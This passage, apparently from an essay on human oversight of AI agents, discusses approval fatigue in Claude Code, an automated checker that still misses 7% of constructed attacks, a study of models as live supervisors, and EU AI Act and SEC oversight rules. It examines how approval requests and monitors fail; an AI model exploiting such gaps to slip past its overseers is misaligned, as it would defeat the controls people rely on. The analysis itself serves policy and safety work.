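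Approval fatigue is a problem for oversight that relies on asking people for approval more often. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes it as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests switched off. The objection to more frequent requests is that they create only an appearance of control if people approve nearly everything.

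The 97% approval rate alone is weak evidence, since most commands are safe and a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them too. The planted commands are a much better test, and they support the objection. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks. Some of these rejections are surely matters of taste, but they suggest that people engage more with a few decisions they understand than with a stream of single commands.

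*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* proposes fewer but deliberate interruptions, rotation of reviewers, training in recognising fatigue, and regular practice of the underlying skills. These proposals draw on research into older kinds of automation, and the paper does not test them on people who oversee agents.

Using another model for the checks avoids fatigue but not every error. The block rate of Anthropic's automated check did not fall as sessions got longer. But in a test with deliberately constructed attacks, it still missed 7% after improvements, and Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. How well a model explains failures is also a poor guide to how well it prevents them. In *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), models watched office agents and replaced one action before it took effect. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at finding mistakes in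 finished runs but the weakest of five models as a live supervisor.

The two sides are partly talking about different timescales. When harm is complete within seconds, a skilled overseer can do no more than an unskilled one, and only a limit, a hold or an automatic stop can help. These measures give people minutes or days to respond, and skill matters a great deal in that time. Crane could rebuild customers' bookings because he knew where else the information was. Knight's staff had 45 minutes, and their attempted repair made things worse. The danger of losing skills is therefore a good reason for regular drills and for doing some tasks by hand, but not for more approval requests.

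### What the law asks

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the most explicit legal rule on human oversight. Providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and interpret, disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure. Under Article 26, organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

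These duties do not apply yet. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists, such as recruitment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Whether an agent is high-risk depends on its intended use, and autonomy alone does not make it high-risk. The duties would therefore cover an agent that ranks job applicants but usually not one that maintains a booking database. Probably none of the systems in the three incidents would have counted as high-risk.

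Article 14 also sets no maximum response time, so a provider might add a stop button to a system that can do irreversible harm in nine seconds. But the Article requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, autonomy and context, which arguably calls for limits or holding periods where a button would be too slow. *Regulating AI Agents* describes the Act's approach to oversight as ill-suited to systems that work largely without people.

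The US SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers to have controls that block orders above preset financial limits before they reach the market. The rule was already in force when Knight's system failed, and the SEC found that Knight had broken it for at least a year.
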